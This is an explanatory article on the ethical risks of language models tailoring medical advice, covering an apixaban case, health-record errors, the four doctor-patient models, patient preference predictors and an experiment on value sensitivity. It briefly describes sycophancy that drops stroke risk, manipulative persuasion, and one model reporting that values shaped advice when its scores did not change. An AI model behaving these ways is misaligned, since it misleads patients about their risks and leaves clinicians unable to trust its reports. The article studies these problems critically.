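# Ethical risks of tailoring medical advice to individual patients with language models

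## How a language model tailors medical advice

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has received. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and many people now ask them about symptoms, test results and treatments. Tailoring, or personalisation, means adapting the advice to information about the patient, such as their age, other illnesses, medicines, wishes and fears. Doctors do this routinely. When a language model does it, the ethical questions are whether the advice is safe, whether it serves different patients equally well, and whether patients have agreed to how the system uses their information.

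### How many people ask

Roughly a third of American adults use chatbots for health. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI tools in the past year for information or advice about their physical or mental health. Of those users, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes, or 13% of all adults. In June, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults which of eight health-related reasons they had for using chatbots. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% picked at least one. Of all those surveyed, 22% used chatbots to learn about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

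Other polls give different figures, mostly because their questions differ. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier Pew survey, from October 2025, in which 22% got health information from chatbots at least sometimes and another 18% did so rarely. Better evidence of growth comes from a second KFF (2026) poll, conducted in May, in which 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before.

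Some people who ask chatbots about their health never have a clinician check the answer. Of those who asked about physical health, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 19% of all health users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for asking a chatbot. Pasquini and colleagues found that, in late 2025, 23% of people who got health information from chatbots called it highly personalised and 47% called it not too or not at all personalised. For information from doctors and other providers, the shares were 52% and 16%.

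### What the model works from

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. Each time a patient sends a message, software assembles a text called the prompt, which contains the company's instructions and the conversation so far. It may also contain notes from earlier conversations, parts of a medical record or, in some products, web search results. The model computes its answer from the prompt and the weights. It cannot examine the patient, so if the prompt doesn't include the patient's kidney function, the model cannot adjust its advice for it unless the patient reports it in answer to a follow-up question.

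Information about patients can affect a language model's advice through the patient's message, the system's memory, a connected health record, or training. The first three add text to the prompt, while training changes the model's weights.

### One patient, one drug

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Blood thinners (anticoagulants) prevent many of these strokes but cause more bleeding. A hypothetical 81-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation and well-controlled high blood pressure, weighs 68 kg, and takes ibuprofen for her knees. She fears bleeding more than a stroke. She asks a chatbot whether she should take apixaban, a common blood thinner.

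Part of a good answer is medical fact, which is the same for anyone with her risks. Doctors estimate stroke risk with a points score called CHA2DS2-VASc, and she scores 4 because of her age, sex and blood pressure. On HAS-BLED, a similar score for bleeding, she has 2 points, one for age and one for ibuprofen. Vale of York CCG's *AF Patient Decision Aid* (2016), a leaflet from the English health service, shows how many patients with such scores have strokes or major bleeds. Of 1,000 untreated patients with her stroke score, 55 have a stroke within a year, compared with 17 on a blood thinner, or 38 fewer. Among 1,000 patients with her bleeding score, the drug causes 12 major bleeds on top of the 7 that would happen anyway. These figures are a decade old, and England's guideline body, NICE, now prefers a different bleeding score, but they are good enough to show how the decision works.

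Another part depends on her record. Pfizer's prescribing information sets the apixaban dose at 5 mg twice a day, and halves it for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and blood creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. She meets the age condition but not the weight condition, so her dose depends on her creatinine test. NICE's *Atrial fibrillation* (2021) lists anti-inflammatory painkillers like ibuprofen, which she takes, among the bleeding risks that doctors should help patients to change. If she stops taking ibuprofen, her bleeding score falls to 1, and the leaflet's figure for bleeds caused by the blood thinner falls from 12 to 4.

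The rest of the decision depends on her values. NICE recommends offering the drug to people with her stroke score, but also tells clinicians to let personal preferences guide the choice. Healthwise's *AFIB Patient View*, an American decision aid, tells patients that some people and their doctors decide against a blood thinner, for example when the risk of bleeding is high. This is a preference-sensitive decision, meaning that more than one option is reasonable and the best one depends on what the patient values.

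According to the leaflet, the drug prevents 38 strokes and causes 12 major bleeds, so refusing it makes sense only if she considers a major bleed more than about three times as bad as a stroke.

| Patient | Strokes prevented per 1,000 a year | Major bleeds caused per 1,000 a year | Refusal makes sense if a bleed is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman in the example | 38 | 12 | 3.2 strokes |
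| The same woman without ibuprofen | 38 | 4 | 9.5 strokes |
| Someone with stroke score 2, bleeding score 4 | 17 | 21 | 0.8 strokes |

In *Low bleeding acceptance is associated with increased death risk*, Rusin, Konieczyńska and colleagues (2023) asked 167 Polish patients with atrial fibrillation how many major bleeds, from none to twelve, they would endure to prevent one major stroke. The median answer was four, and the middle half of patients answered between two and five. A woman who would not accept even one major bleed to prevent a major stroke is unusual. She may hold a settled and well-informed value, but she may also have the odds wrong. In that case, the most useful reply is to give her the figures and tell her that giving up ibuprofen would remove most of the extra risk.

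Over about four years, 15.9% of the patients who would accept fewer than four bleeds died, compared with 5.9% of the rest. There were only 18 deaths in all, and the more fearful patients also had higher bleeding-risk scores, so fear may not be the cause. But patients who skipped or interrupted their treatment would accept a median of two bleeds, compared with five for those who kept to it, so fear could plausibly do harm by leading patients to miss treatment.

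### The same question by four routes

If a patient asks a language model about apixaban and says nothing about herself, the model can give only general advice. If she adds her age, that she takes ibuprofen and that she is afraid, the model can use all three to shape its answer. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, simulated this kind of disclosure by adding one sentence in the patient's voice to a case description, for instance that quality of life matters more to the patient than length of life. Messages also carry signals that patients never meant as medical information. *The Medium is the Message* reports that changing the non-clinical content of patients' messages altered models' treatment recommendations, with disparities between the sexes.

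Memory is information about a user that a system stores from earlier conversations and supplies to the model later. Suppose that in the spring she told the same chatbot about her brother, who had a brain haemorrhage while taking warfarin, an older blood thinner. The system stored a short note that she is anxious about bleeding. When she asks her bare question in the autumn, the software adds the note to the prompt, and the answer is more cautious about the drug although she has mentioned no fear that day. Memory spares her from repeating herself, but it can also lead the model to respond to a worry she has since talked through with her cardiologist, or to mistake her brother's haemorrhage for her own.

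Several companies now let users connect a personal health record, a collection of their diagnoses, medicines, test results and clinical notes, to products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Health. The record can supply information a patient would not think to mention, such as her creatinine. In a Google study, *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model either a summary averaging 269 words or full notes averaging almost 13,000. Notes of that length may contain several creatinine results. If her latest is 1.6, she needs the half dose, but an answer based on a 1.1 from three years ago would give her twice that. Mistakes about time, such as using old test results or treating discontinued medicines as current, were the largest group of record-related errors in the study, though they were uncommon. Even if the record contains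 enough to set her dose, it may contain nothing about how she weighs the risk of a bleed against the risk of a stroke.

Training shapes a model's advice before a patient asks for it. After the initial training, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples or preferences. In preference optimisation, a common form of fine-tuning, a person or another model marks the better of two answers, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. The model's advice therefore depends partly on whose judgement the marking reflects. *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* compared 152 patients with 164 physicians and found that the two groups weighed strokes and bleeds differently. A model that learns from doctors' choices may pick up the doctors' trade-off between these risks.

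When a patient states no preference, the model's advice follows the leaning it acquired in training, called its default value orientation. Basu asked four models to rate how aggressive their own advice was, from 1 to 5, when the patient had expressed no wishes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. This is a rough measure because it relies on only two cases and self-reported scores, but it suggests that a patient's choice of chatbot could affect how aggressive the advice is before she has said anything about herself.

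Training can also produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when this makes its answer less accurate. If she writes that blood thinners make people bleed to death and that she is surely right to refuse, a sycophantic answer agrees and may leave out the 38 strokes. Her values can properly change the recommendation, but they don't change the risks, so an answer that respects her preference still gives her both numbers, mentions the ibuprofen, and accepts that the decision is hers. She may refuse the drug after either answer, but only the second lets her decide on true information.

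The 38 in 1,000 remains an average however much data the system has about the patient, and nobody can tell her whether she is one of the 38. In *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions*, Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues (2026) identify three cases in which a model trained on populations can be relied on to pick the best treatment for an individual: the treatment works for everyone, it works for everyone in a recognisable situation, or the model has enough information about the patient and has learned which treatment is best for every combination of patient and context. The third is hard to achieve. They cite models that predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to treatment fairly well within one trial but no better than chance in others. They propose N-of-1 trials, in which one patient alternates between treatments and records the results. These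 trials suit chronic pain but not stroke prevention, because strokes are rare and the damage is often permanent.

### How researchers test tailored advice

Much of the evidence on tailoring comes from vignettes, short written patient cases that researchers use to test a clinician or a model. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* gave six models a vignette similar to the example here, in which a 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation has been treated in hospital for a bleeding ulcer and the question is whether to restart her apixaban before she goes home. Vignettes let researchers change one detail and keep the rest the same, but they also give the model a tidy summary that a real patient might never write.

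Thousands of answers are too many for doctors to grade, so researchers often use a model judge, or autorater, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. Sayres and colleagues used one to grade the answers to all 2,257 questions and had clinicians rate the answers to 95 of them. On those 95 questions, the model judge rated answers based on the full record as more helpful than answers based on the short summary, but the clinicians' ratings showed no significant difference.

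### Safety, fairness and consent

Tailoring can catch a danger that general advice misses, such as a patient's ibuprofen use or failing kidneys. It can also cause harm if the model relies on an outdated record or adjusts its description of the risks to suit what the patient hopes to hear.

Tailoring could make medical advice fairer by giving people who have no regular doctor advice that fits their circumstances. In KFF's March poll, 18% of people who used chatbots for health said that not having a regular doctor was a major reason. But tailoring could also give some patients worse advice because of who they are or how they write.

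Consent covers both the treatment and the use of the patient's data. Tailoring can bring a patient's wishes into a decision that doctors have traditionally made from a risk score, as *Patient-Selection of a Clinical Trial Primary Outcome* describes for blood thinners. But the system can also steer patients with facts they did not know it had kept, and what they disclose can be used to train later models. KFF notes that companies commonly train chatbots on users' conversations, although some have promised to exclude conversations with their health products. A UC San Diego Health expert explains in The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) that most tools let users opt out, but that doing so takes vigilance. Among people who had already given an AI tool their medical information, 65% told KFF that they were concerned about its privacy.

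## The ethical arguments for and against tailoring

### The case for tailoring

Any recommendation about treatment combines an estimate of what is likely to happen with a judgement about how much each outcome matters. The case for tailoring advice to a patient's values concerns the judgement:

1. In a preference-sensitive decision, the best option depends on how much weight each outcome gets.
2. Whoever recommends an option has given the outcomes some weights, knowingly or not.
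3. Weights that do not come from the patient come from someone else.
4. A competent patient, who has to live with the result, has the best claim to set them.

If all this is right, a recommendation in such a decision should weigh the outcomes as the patient does, and uniform advice imposes someone else's priorities. IBM's Watson for Oncology, an early adviser on cancer treatment, ranked treatments by how far they extended life rather than by quality of life. A patient who would give up some months of life to avoid a harsh treatment got a ranking based on a trade-off she rejects. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* (Zohny, Allen and colleagues, 2025) repeats an earlier warning that this amounts to "machine paternalism".

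Values also shape medical tools much simpler than language models. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the standard equation that estimates kidney function from creatinine. Until 2021, guidelines told doctors to adjust the result according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment made the estimate more accurate, but major hospitals challenged it over concerns that it delayed kidney transplants and treated race as biology. A national task force then recommended an equation without it. In language models, values can enter through the human judgements that guide fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors made these judgements for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

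The claim that patients should set the weights is the easiest to dispute, because some patients feel overwhelmed and would rather have clear guidance from an expert. But that is also a preference, and a system can respect it by recommending what most doctors would. In *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, however, which compared five ways of eliciting preferences, 121 of 123 participants agreed that it was important to them to express their preferences in detail when choosing a therapy. Only 85 of 119 agreed that the methods had helped them become aware of those preferences.

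The argument supports tailoring advice to a patient's values, but not tailoring the facts. Yu and colleagues draw on medical decision analysis, a method from the 1950s that separates the probability of an outcome from its utility, a number for how good or bad the patient considers it. An option's overall value is the sum of probability times utility across its possible outcomes. One way to measure utility is the standard gamble, in which a patient chooses between ten years in poor health for certain and a treatment that gives ten years in normal health with probability *p* but otherwise kills her. The interviewer varies *p* until she has no preference. If that happens at 0.9, her utility for poor health is 0.9, on a scale where death is 0 and normal health is 1.

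For the 81-year-old woman deciding about apixaban, fear of bleeding changes how bad a bleed would be for her (its utility), while giving up ibuprofen changes how likely one is. Much of the trouble with tailoring comes from confusing these two effects.

### Four models of the doctor's role

In 1992 Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described four models of the doctor-patient relationship, which differ mainly in whose values count and how settled the patient's values are. Here is how each model applies to the woman who fears bleeding.

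| Model | What the doctor does | What she might hear |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Judges what is best for her and puts that ahead of her preferences | Start apixaban and stop the ibuprofen |
| Informative | Gives her the facts and leaves the choice to her | 38 fewer strokes and 12 more major bleeds per 1,000 patients a year, or 4 more bleeds without ibuprofen |
| Interpretive | Gives her the facts and helps her work out what she values | What would a major bleed mean for your life, and what would a disabling stroke mean? |
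| Deliberative | Also discusses which values deserve priority, and may try to persuade her without coercion | Keeping your independence may deserve more weight than avoiding a bleed, for these reasons |

No single model suits everyone. An emergency may leave no time to explore a patient's values, and the deliberative model takes time and skill that many clinics lack. Zohny and colleagues therefore propose a chatbot that lets patients choose among the four models and switch at any time. They argue that patients who care about their autonomy have reason to want a say in how the conversation goes as well as in its outcome.

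To show that this is feasible, they gave GPT-4 the Emanuels' example, a 43-year-old woman with a 3.5 cm breast tumour, and had it write a conversation for each of the four approaches. GPT-4 wrote both the doctor's and the patient's lines, so the exercise shows that a language model can imitate the approaches, but not that patients benefit from choosing one.

The published extracts also suggest that the patient would be choosing more than a "communication style". The paternalistic doctor recommends removing the breast, while the deliberative doctor suggests removing only the tumour and adding radiation. Different recommendations may be legitimate if they rest on different values. But the paternalistic doctor also makes a factual error by presenting the larger operation as a way "to prevent any possibility of recurrence", which no operation can do. A patient who chooses a directive doctor should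 still get accurate information.

Zohny and colleagues raise the objection that patients may pick whichever model confirms their habits. Someone with false beliefs about her illness may choose the informative model and never be challenged, and someone who defers too easily may choose the paternalistic one and defer more. Patients who take whichever doctor they get at least meet some variety. Zohny and colleagues reply that leaving this to chance is also unfair, particularly to patients who struggle with medical language, and that a chatbot can explain the drawbacks of each model before the patient chooses. They also built a chatbot that plays devil's advocate. Their reply works for decision-making habits, since patients can reasonably differ in how much challenge they want. It is weaker for false beliefs, because a patient can't ask for a correction she doesn't know she needs. A good doctor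 would correct her under any of the four models, and a chatbot should do the same.

### Steering values that are still forming

Tailoring advice to a patient's values assumes that the patient already has them. Many patients have never weighed the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed, and they form a preference only while deciding. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, warn that a language model could interfere at this point by "subtly steering patients toward certain value hierarchies". But they also think that people rarely make important decisions alone, and that a model could be one more source of support, like a knowledgeable friend.

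A chatbot could steer a patient's values through ordinary questions. If it asks about bleeding before it mentions strokes, or asks how many months of life she would trade for comfort, the way it asks suggests how to weigh one against the other. If she adopts a similar weighting, the model then tailors its recommendation to a value it helped create. A system with memory may also store that value and present it next time as her considered view.

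The best reply is that there is no neutral way to ask. Doctors also have to put one option first, and Allen and colleagues point out that small gifts from industry affect what they prescribe and that payment per procedure rewards doing more. A developer can at least audit a model, for example by checking whether it describes an operation by its survival rate or its death rate. But this reply justifies influence in general, and a model's influence may be worse than a doctor's in two ways. First, *Accountability for large language models in health care* argues that a confident tone and apparent completeness can amplify framing effects, while nobody is clearly accountable for the result. Second, the leanings of thousands of doctors partly cancel out, whereas one widely used model influences everyone in the same direction. However, a developer who finds a bad framing in that model can correct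 it for everyone at once.

Steering is also hard to detect. A difference in choices between patients who used a model and those who didn't would not prove steering, because good support would change choices too. Allen and colleagues suggest checking whether the patient's choice matches her values and stays stable, whether she can explain her reasons, how much she remembers, and whether she feels the decision was hers. A model that shaped her values first could pass most of these checks, because her choice would then match those values. Recording values beforehand helps, but only for patients who already have values to record. A more direct test would be to randomise the order and wording of the questions and check whether similar patients end up with different values.

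In the consent process that Allen and colleagues propose, a doctor discusses the patient's goals first, the patient then talks to the model, and the doctor reads a report of that conversation before confirming consent. This would help the doctor catch some steering, but it would not protect people who consult a chatbot at home and never follow up with a clinician.

### Whose perspective the model adopts

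Yu and colleagues describe a healthy 14-year-old boy who is short, though not unusually so, and whose growth hormone level falls in a range that experts dispute. Two years of daily injections might add about two centimetres to his height, or nothing. The researchers gave GPT-4 the case three times, telling it to take the perspective of the treating doctor, the insurance company or the boy's parents. According to Basu, its assessments of risk and benefit differed. The objection is that such an assessment looks like a medical finding but depends on whose perspective the model is told to take.

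This is a single case chosen as an illustration, but the objection doesn't depend on having many. The reply from decision analysis is that some divergence is correct. The boy may care a lot about two centimetres and the insurer may not, so the same probabilities should lead them to different conclusions. The divergence becomes a fault if the model's estimate of the chance of growing changes with its role, or if the patient doesn't know which role it has. A family using an insurer's chatbot could get advice that favours saving money even though all its numbers are accurate.

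Basu cites Grote and Berens for the argument that general-purpose models make threats to patient autonomy more complex, partly because their recommendations may reflect built-in values rather than the patient's. Critics could see the kidney equation's adjustment for race and argue about it, but nobody can find the corresponding term among a language model's billions of weights. Anyone who writes instructions for the model can also shift its values again. The best available answer is to measure a model's leanings from its outputs and publish them, which researchers have begun to do.

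### Persuasion the patient does not notice

Even a patient with settled values can be talked out of them. Zohny and colleagues cite a preregistered experiment in which GPT-4 changed people's minds in debates more often than human opponents did, especially when it had personal information about the person it was debating. Tailoring gives a model this kind of information. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result probably understates what current models can do.

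Persuasion isn't wrong in itself. Deliberative doctors practise it openly, and in another experiment GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, with lasting effects. The useful distinction is between giving someone relevant reasons and exploiting a bias. Suppose a chatbot reminds the 81-year-old woman of her brother's brain haemorrhage just as she is leaning towards apixaban. The reminder is true, but it would sway her by frightening her. Her brother was taking warfarin, a different drug, and one relative's case is much weaker evidence about her risk than the figures are.

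Zohny and colleagues suggest warning patients about persuasion, encouraging them to talk to a clinician, and having a second model check whether the first is manipulating them. The second model could detect a false statement more easily than a true one chosen for its emotional effect, and it would need the same information about the patient as the first. A simple standard is whether the patient would object if she learned why the system had chosen a particular fact.

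### What no preference should remove

In 2024 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues considered these problems for language models in general, in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models*. They argue that adapting a model to each user's values could make it more useful and reduce the power of a few developers to set norms for everyone, but that doing so without bounds risks profiling users, reinforcing biases and exploiting vulnerable people. They leave open where the bounds should lie and who should set them. An earlier version of the paper proposed three tiers, in which users' preferences apply within limits set by the provider, which must itself stay within limits set by law.

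In medicine, the split between probability and utility suggests where to start. A patient's preferences may change the recommendation, but they should not remove any of the following:

- the size of the main benefits and harms of each reasonable option, including no treatment
- dangers specific to her, such as taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner
- signs that call for urgent care, such as black stools or a sudden severe headache while taking the drug
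- the correction of a false belief on which her choice depends
- the fact that something important is missing, such as a recent creatinine result.

The difficult case for this list is a patient who does not want to know how ill she is. Allen and colleagues note that in some cultures people discuss serious illness through euphemism or not at all, and they would let patients say how directly a model should talk about a diagnosis. That seems right, and it means that the rules must be stricter about false statements than about omissions. If the patient declines to hear her odds, the system can leave them out, but it may not tell her they are better than they are. She cannot sensibly decline the warning about black stools, because she has to act on it. The system need not repeat the same warnings in every answer, since patients will learn to skip them if it does.

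### Predicting what a silent patient would choose

Tailoring is hardest to justify when the patient can no longer correct it. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose brain was badly damaged when her heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

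Many legal systems tell relatives in this position to use substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a question of fact, what she would have chosen, and a moral claim, that her choice should settle the matter. Earp and colleagues accept the moral claim for the sake of argument and offer a new way to answer the factual question:

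1. Doctors and relatives should choose what the patient would have chosen.
2. Relatives often guess wrong, and many find the responsibility distressing.
3. A language model fine-tuned on the patient's own words and past choices could guess better, using evidence that is really about her.

Proponents of a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, conclude that relatives and doctors should have its predictions to help them decide for a patient. An earlier proposal would have predicted patients' choices from surveys of people of similar age, sex and background, but critics complained that it treated a patient as a typical member of her group. The P4 would instead learn from her own emails, social media posts, health records and answers to questionnaires, with extra training on the medically relevant material. It would estimate which treatment she would want, how much say she would want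 her family to have, and how sure she was.

One objection is that even a correct prediction of what a patient wants does not respect autonomy. The philosopher Annoni argues that autonomy requires an act of self-determination, such as signing an advance directive, and that a guess about someone's inclinations is not one. Earp and colleagues answer that the predictor draws on what the patient herself said and did. Annoni may be right that a prediction lacks the authority of a decision, but relatives' guesses lack it too, and doctors rely on those every day. His argument is a stronger objection to letting a prediction determine treatment than to consulting one.

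In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) makes a more practical objection. If the patient's messages and records show what she wanted, the family can read them, and the predictor is unnecessary. If they don't, the predictor fills the gap with patterns from its general training, and its answer only looks personal. Nobody can tell from the output whether it reflects the patient's own views or those general patterns. In her example, Alice spent most of her life in a church that forbids withdrawing life support, and she often repeated its teaching. She recently told a close friend that she had doubts, but kept repeating the teaching to her family because she feared judgement. A fine-tuned model would probably reproduce the view she expressed most often.

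The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because a person's writing may contain many weak hints that are informative only when combined, and statistical models are good at combining them. Telling a real inference from a generic guess remains a serious problem. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to a similar worry from Starke and Jox by saying that developers can adjust how strongly fine-tuning overrides general training, and that only experiments will show how well this works.

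Marchegiani would instead build a search tool that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word, with dates and sources, sorted for and against the treatment. This lets the family see that Alice's doubts were recent and private. It also exposes her and her friends' private messages more than a prediction would. The tool still involves interpretation. Marchegiani's sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life support, although someone can be willing to donate after death and still want every effort made to keep them alive.

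Critics also doubt that the data reflect what patients want, because people perform for an audience on social media and, as *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes, medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. Earp and colleagues reply that people perform in advance directives too, and that patients should choose which sources to include. Others fear that relatives will feel unable to contradict a machine that claims to speak for the patient. Defenders reply that using the model should be optional and that people should keep the final decision. These rules protect families formally, but relatives will find a confident prediction hard to ignore once they have seen it. The original proposal concedes that language models sound equally confident whether or not they have good grounds.

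### How accurate the predictions are

As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished building and testing a detailed prototype. The closest thing to a test was *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by two of their critics, Starke and Jox, and colleagues. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another used data that health records are likely to contain, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

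How impressive this is depends on the figure used for relatives' accuracy. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* puts it at no more than about 68% in most studies, while Earp and colleagues put it barely above chance, although both cite the same 2006 review. Part of the gap may arise because Earp and colleagues refer to cases where the medically best treatment is unclear. The Swiss models are hardly an improvement on 68%, so the direct comparison with partners is better evidence. However, that comparison covers only one yes-or-no question, and the models learned from survey answers rather than from anyone's writing.

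Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers from Stanford and Google DeepMind had language models interview 1,052 people for about two hours each and then answer survey questions in their place. The models scored about 85%, and Earp and colleagues say a medical version that matched this score would do much better than most relatives. But the score is measured relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a model that scores 85% gets only 68% right, which is no better than the higher estimate for relatives. Marchegiani adds that the researchers put each interview into the prompt instead of fine-tuning the models, so the study did not test the method that Earp and colleagues propose.

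A predictor of patients' preferences cannot be more reliable than the preferences themselves. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways. Once a patient has lost capacity, nobody can check a prediction with her. Researchers can only test predictors on people who can still state their preferences, using imagined situations, where they might choose differently than they would in reality.

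These tests also measure something slightly different from what the predictor is meant to predict. The philosopher Schwan asked whether it should predict what a patient would actually choose or what best fits her deeper values, and Earp and colleagues chose her deeper values. They would not withhold an intravenous drug because a phobia of needles had once made the patient refuse it. But in accuracy tests, a prediction is correct if it matches what people say they would choose, even if a phobia drives that choice. If the woman who fears bleeding lost capacity after a stroke, someone would still have to decide whether her fear was one of her values or an obstacle to them, and even a record of everything she ever wrote might not settle the question.

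## Experiments on whether models follow a patient's stated values

In February 2026, Basu tested whether models change their advice when a patient says what matters to her. Basu gave the models the same cases with different statements from the patient.

### Two cases, thirteen endings

The cases came from 98,759 anonymised notes about people on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Software searched the notes for signs of a preference-sensitive decision and turned 22 of them into vignettes. Basu used two in the main experiment, one about a patient on chemotherapy who had no primary care doctor and one about a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

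Each vignette had 13 versions. In the control version, the patient stated no preference. In each of the other 12, the patient made one of two opposite statements on one of six subjects. For four of the subjects, Basu decided in advance which way each statement should move the advice.

| Subject | Should make advice more aggressive | Should make advice less aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Length or quality of life | Wants to live as long as possible, despite side effects | Puts quality of life first |
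| Risk | Accepts more risk for a chance of a better outcome | Wants the safest option, even if it may help less |
| Cost | Cost doesn't matter | Prefers cheaper options where reasonable |
| Type of treatment | Prefers conventional medicine | Wants to try natural and drug-free approaches first |

The other two subjects were how complicated a plan the patient could manage and how much she wanted to decide for herself. Basu expected these to affect the number of options or the complexity of the plan, so neither subject had an expected direction.

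Four models answered every version once, for a total of 2 × 13 × 4 = 104 trials. They were GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The prompt told each model to act as a physician's assistant and to work any stated preferences into its reasoning. Each model rated the aggressiveness of its own advice from 1 to 5 and recorded whether it had acknowledged the patient's values.

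Basu calculated four measures from the answers:

- The **default value orientation** is the average aggressiveness score in the control version.
- The **value sensitivity index** is the size of the change in that score after a statement, divided by 4, the largest change the scale allows.
- The **directional concordance rate** is the share of the eight statements in the table for which the score moved in the expected direction.
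- The **value acknowledgement rate** is the share of answers to a stated preference in which the model reported acknowledging it.

For example, GPT-5.2's average score was 3.5 when the patient stated no preference and 2.0 when the patient wanted the safest option. Dividing the 1.5-point change by 4 gives a sensitivity of 0.375.

### What the models did

| Model | Default score | Mean sensitivity | Mean change in points | Moved as expected |
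|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 (0.75) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 (0.75) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 (0.625) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 (1.0) |

Every model changed its advice in response to some statements, most of all those about risk and length of life. Basu's figures for individual statements show that the models rarely changed their advice in the wrong direction. In six of the seven misses, the score did not change at all. Gemini's score, for instance, stayed the same when the patient put quality of life first. In the seventh, GPT-5.2's advice became slightly less aggressive when the patient preferred conventional medicine. That may not be a mistake, since conventional treatment can be cautious.

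The models' default scores differed from each other by about as much as patients' statements changed them. GPT-5.2 scored 2.0 when the patient wanted the safest option, while Claude and Gemini scored 2.0 when the patient said nothing about their values. If the scores mean the same thing across models, which nobody has checked, a patient would have to ask GPT-5.2 for caution to get advice as cautious as Claude and Gemini give by default.

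All four models marked the patient's values as acknowledged every time. This is weak evidence, because the prompt told them to take preferences into account and then asked whether they had. GPT-5.2 also marked the patient's values as having influenced every recommendation, which is more worrying because its score did not change in either case when the patient said cost didn't matter. The wording of the advice may still have changed, but a doctor can't treat the model's self-report as proof that it did.

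Basu writes that the average changes, 0.5 to 1.1 points, are 3% to 7% of the maximum. These percentages are miscalculated. The maximum is 4 points, so the correct figures are 13% to 27%, about four times as large.

### How far the advice should move

Even the corrected percentages don't show whether the models moved far enough. A change of 100% would mean moving from one end of the scale to the other, which none of the statements obviously required. The index also depends on where a model starts. A model with a default of 2 can fall by only one point, so it cannot score above 0.25 for a cautious patient. This helps explain why Claude and Gemini moved by two points for the patient who accepted risk but by only half a point for the one who wanted safety. GPT-5.2 started higher and showed the opposite pattern.

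A change in a patient's stated values should not always change the advice. For the 81-year-old woman considering apixaban, refusal makes sense only if she thinks a major bleed is more than 3.2 times as bad as a stroke. The model should therefore recommend apixaban whether she says a bleed is equally bad or three times as bad, and advise against it if she says four times. The index gives credit for any change in the advice, so a sycophantic model could score well on it.

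The expected directions are open to dispute too. For someone with chest discomfort, the safest option may be more tests rather than fewer. Clinicians would set a better standard if they decided, without seeing the models' answers, what each patient should be told. Basu plans a larger study with 20 to 30 vignettes, repeated runs and a panel of clinicians to assess the answers blind.

Until then, the numbers for individual models are very uncertain. GPT-5.2's default of 3.5, for instance, is the average of one 4 and one 3. DeepSeek-R1 ran on a Mac, so it was probably a much smaller model trained to imitate the full version, and its high scores may not apply to the full version. The experiment shows that models can respond to a single sentence about a patient's values, but its results are too uncertain to rank the models by how well they do it.

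### Six changes to the prompt

Basu also tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive, using only the chest-discomfort case, in another 78 trials.

| Addition to the prompt | Mean sensitivity | Moved as expected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values and explain how each affected the decision | 0.146 | 4 of 8 |
| Score each option on several criteria, weighted by the patient's values | 0.229 | 5 of 8 |
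| Explain what would change if the patient had the opposite values | 0.229 | 4 of 8 |
| Follow examples of how values should shift advice | 0.229 | 4 of 8 |
| Send the answer to an "ethics auditor", a second request to a model | 0.167 | 4 of 8 |
| Report its own default leanings first | 0.229 | 5 of 8 |

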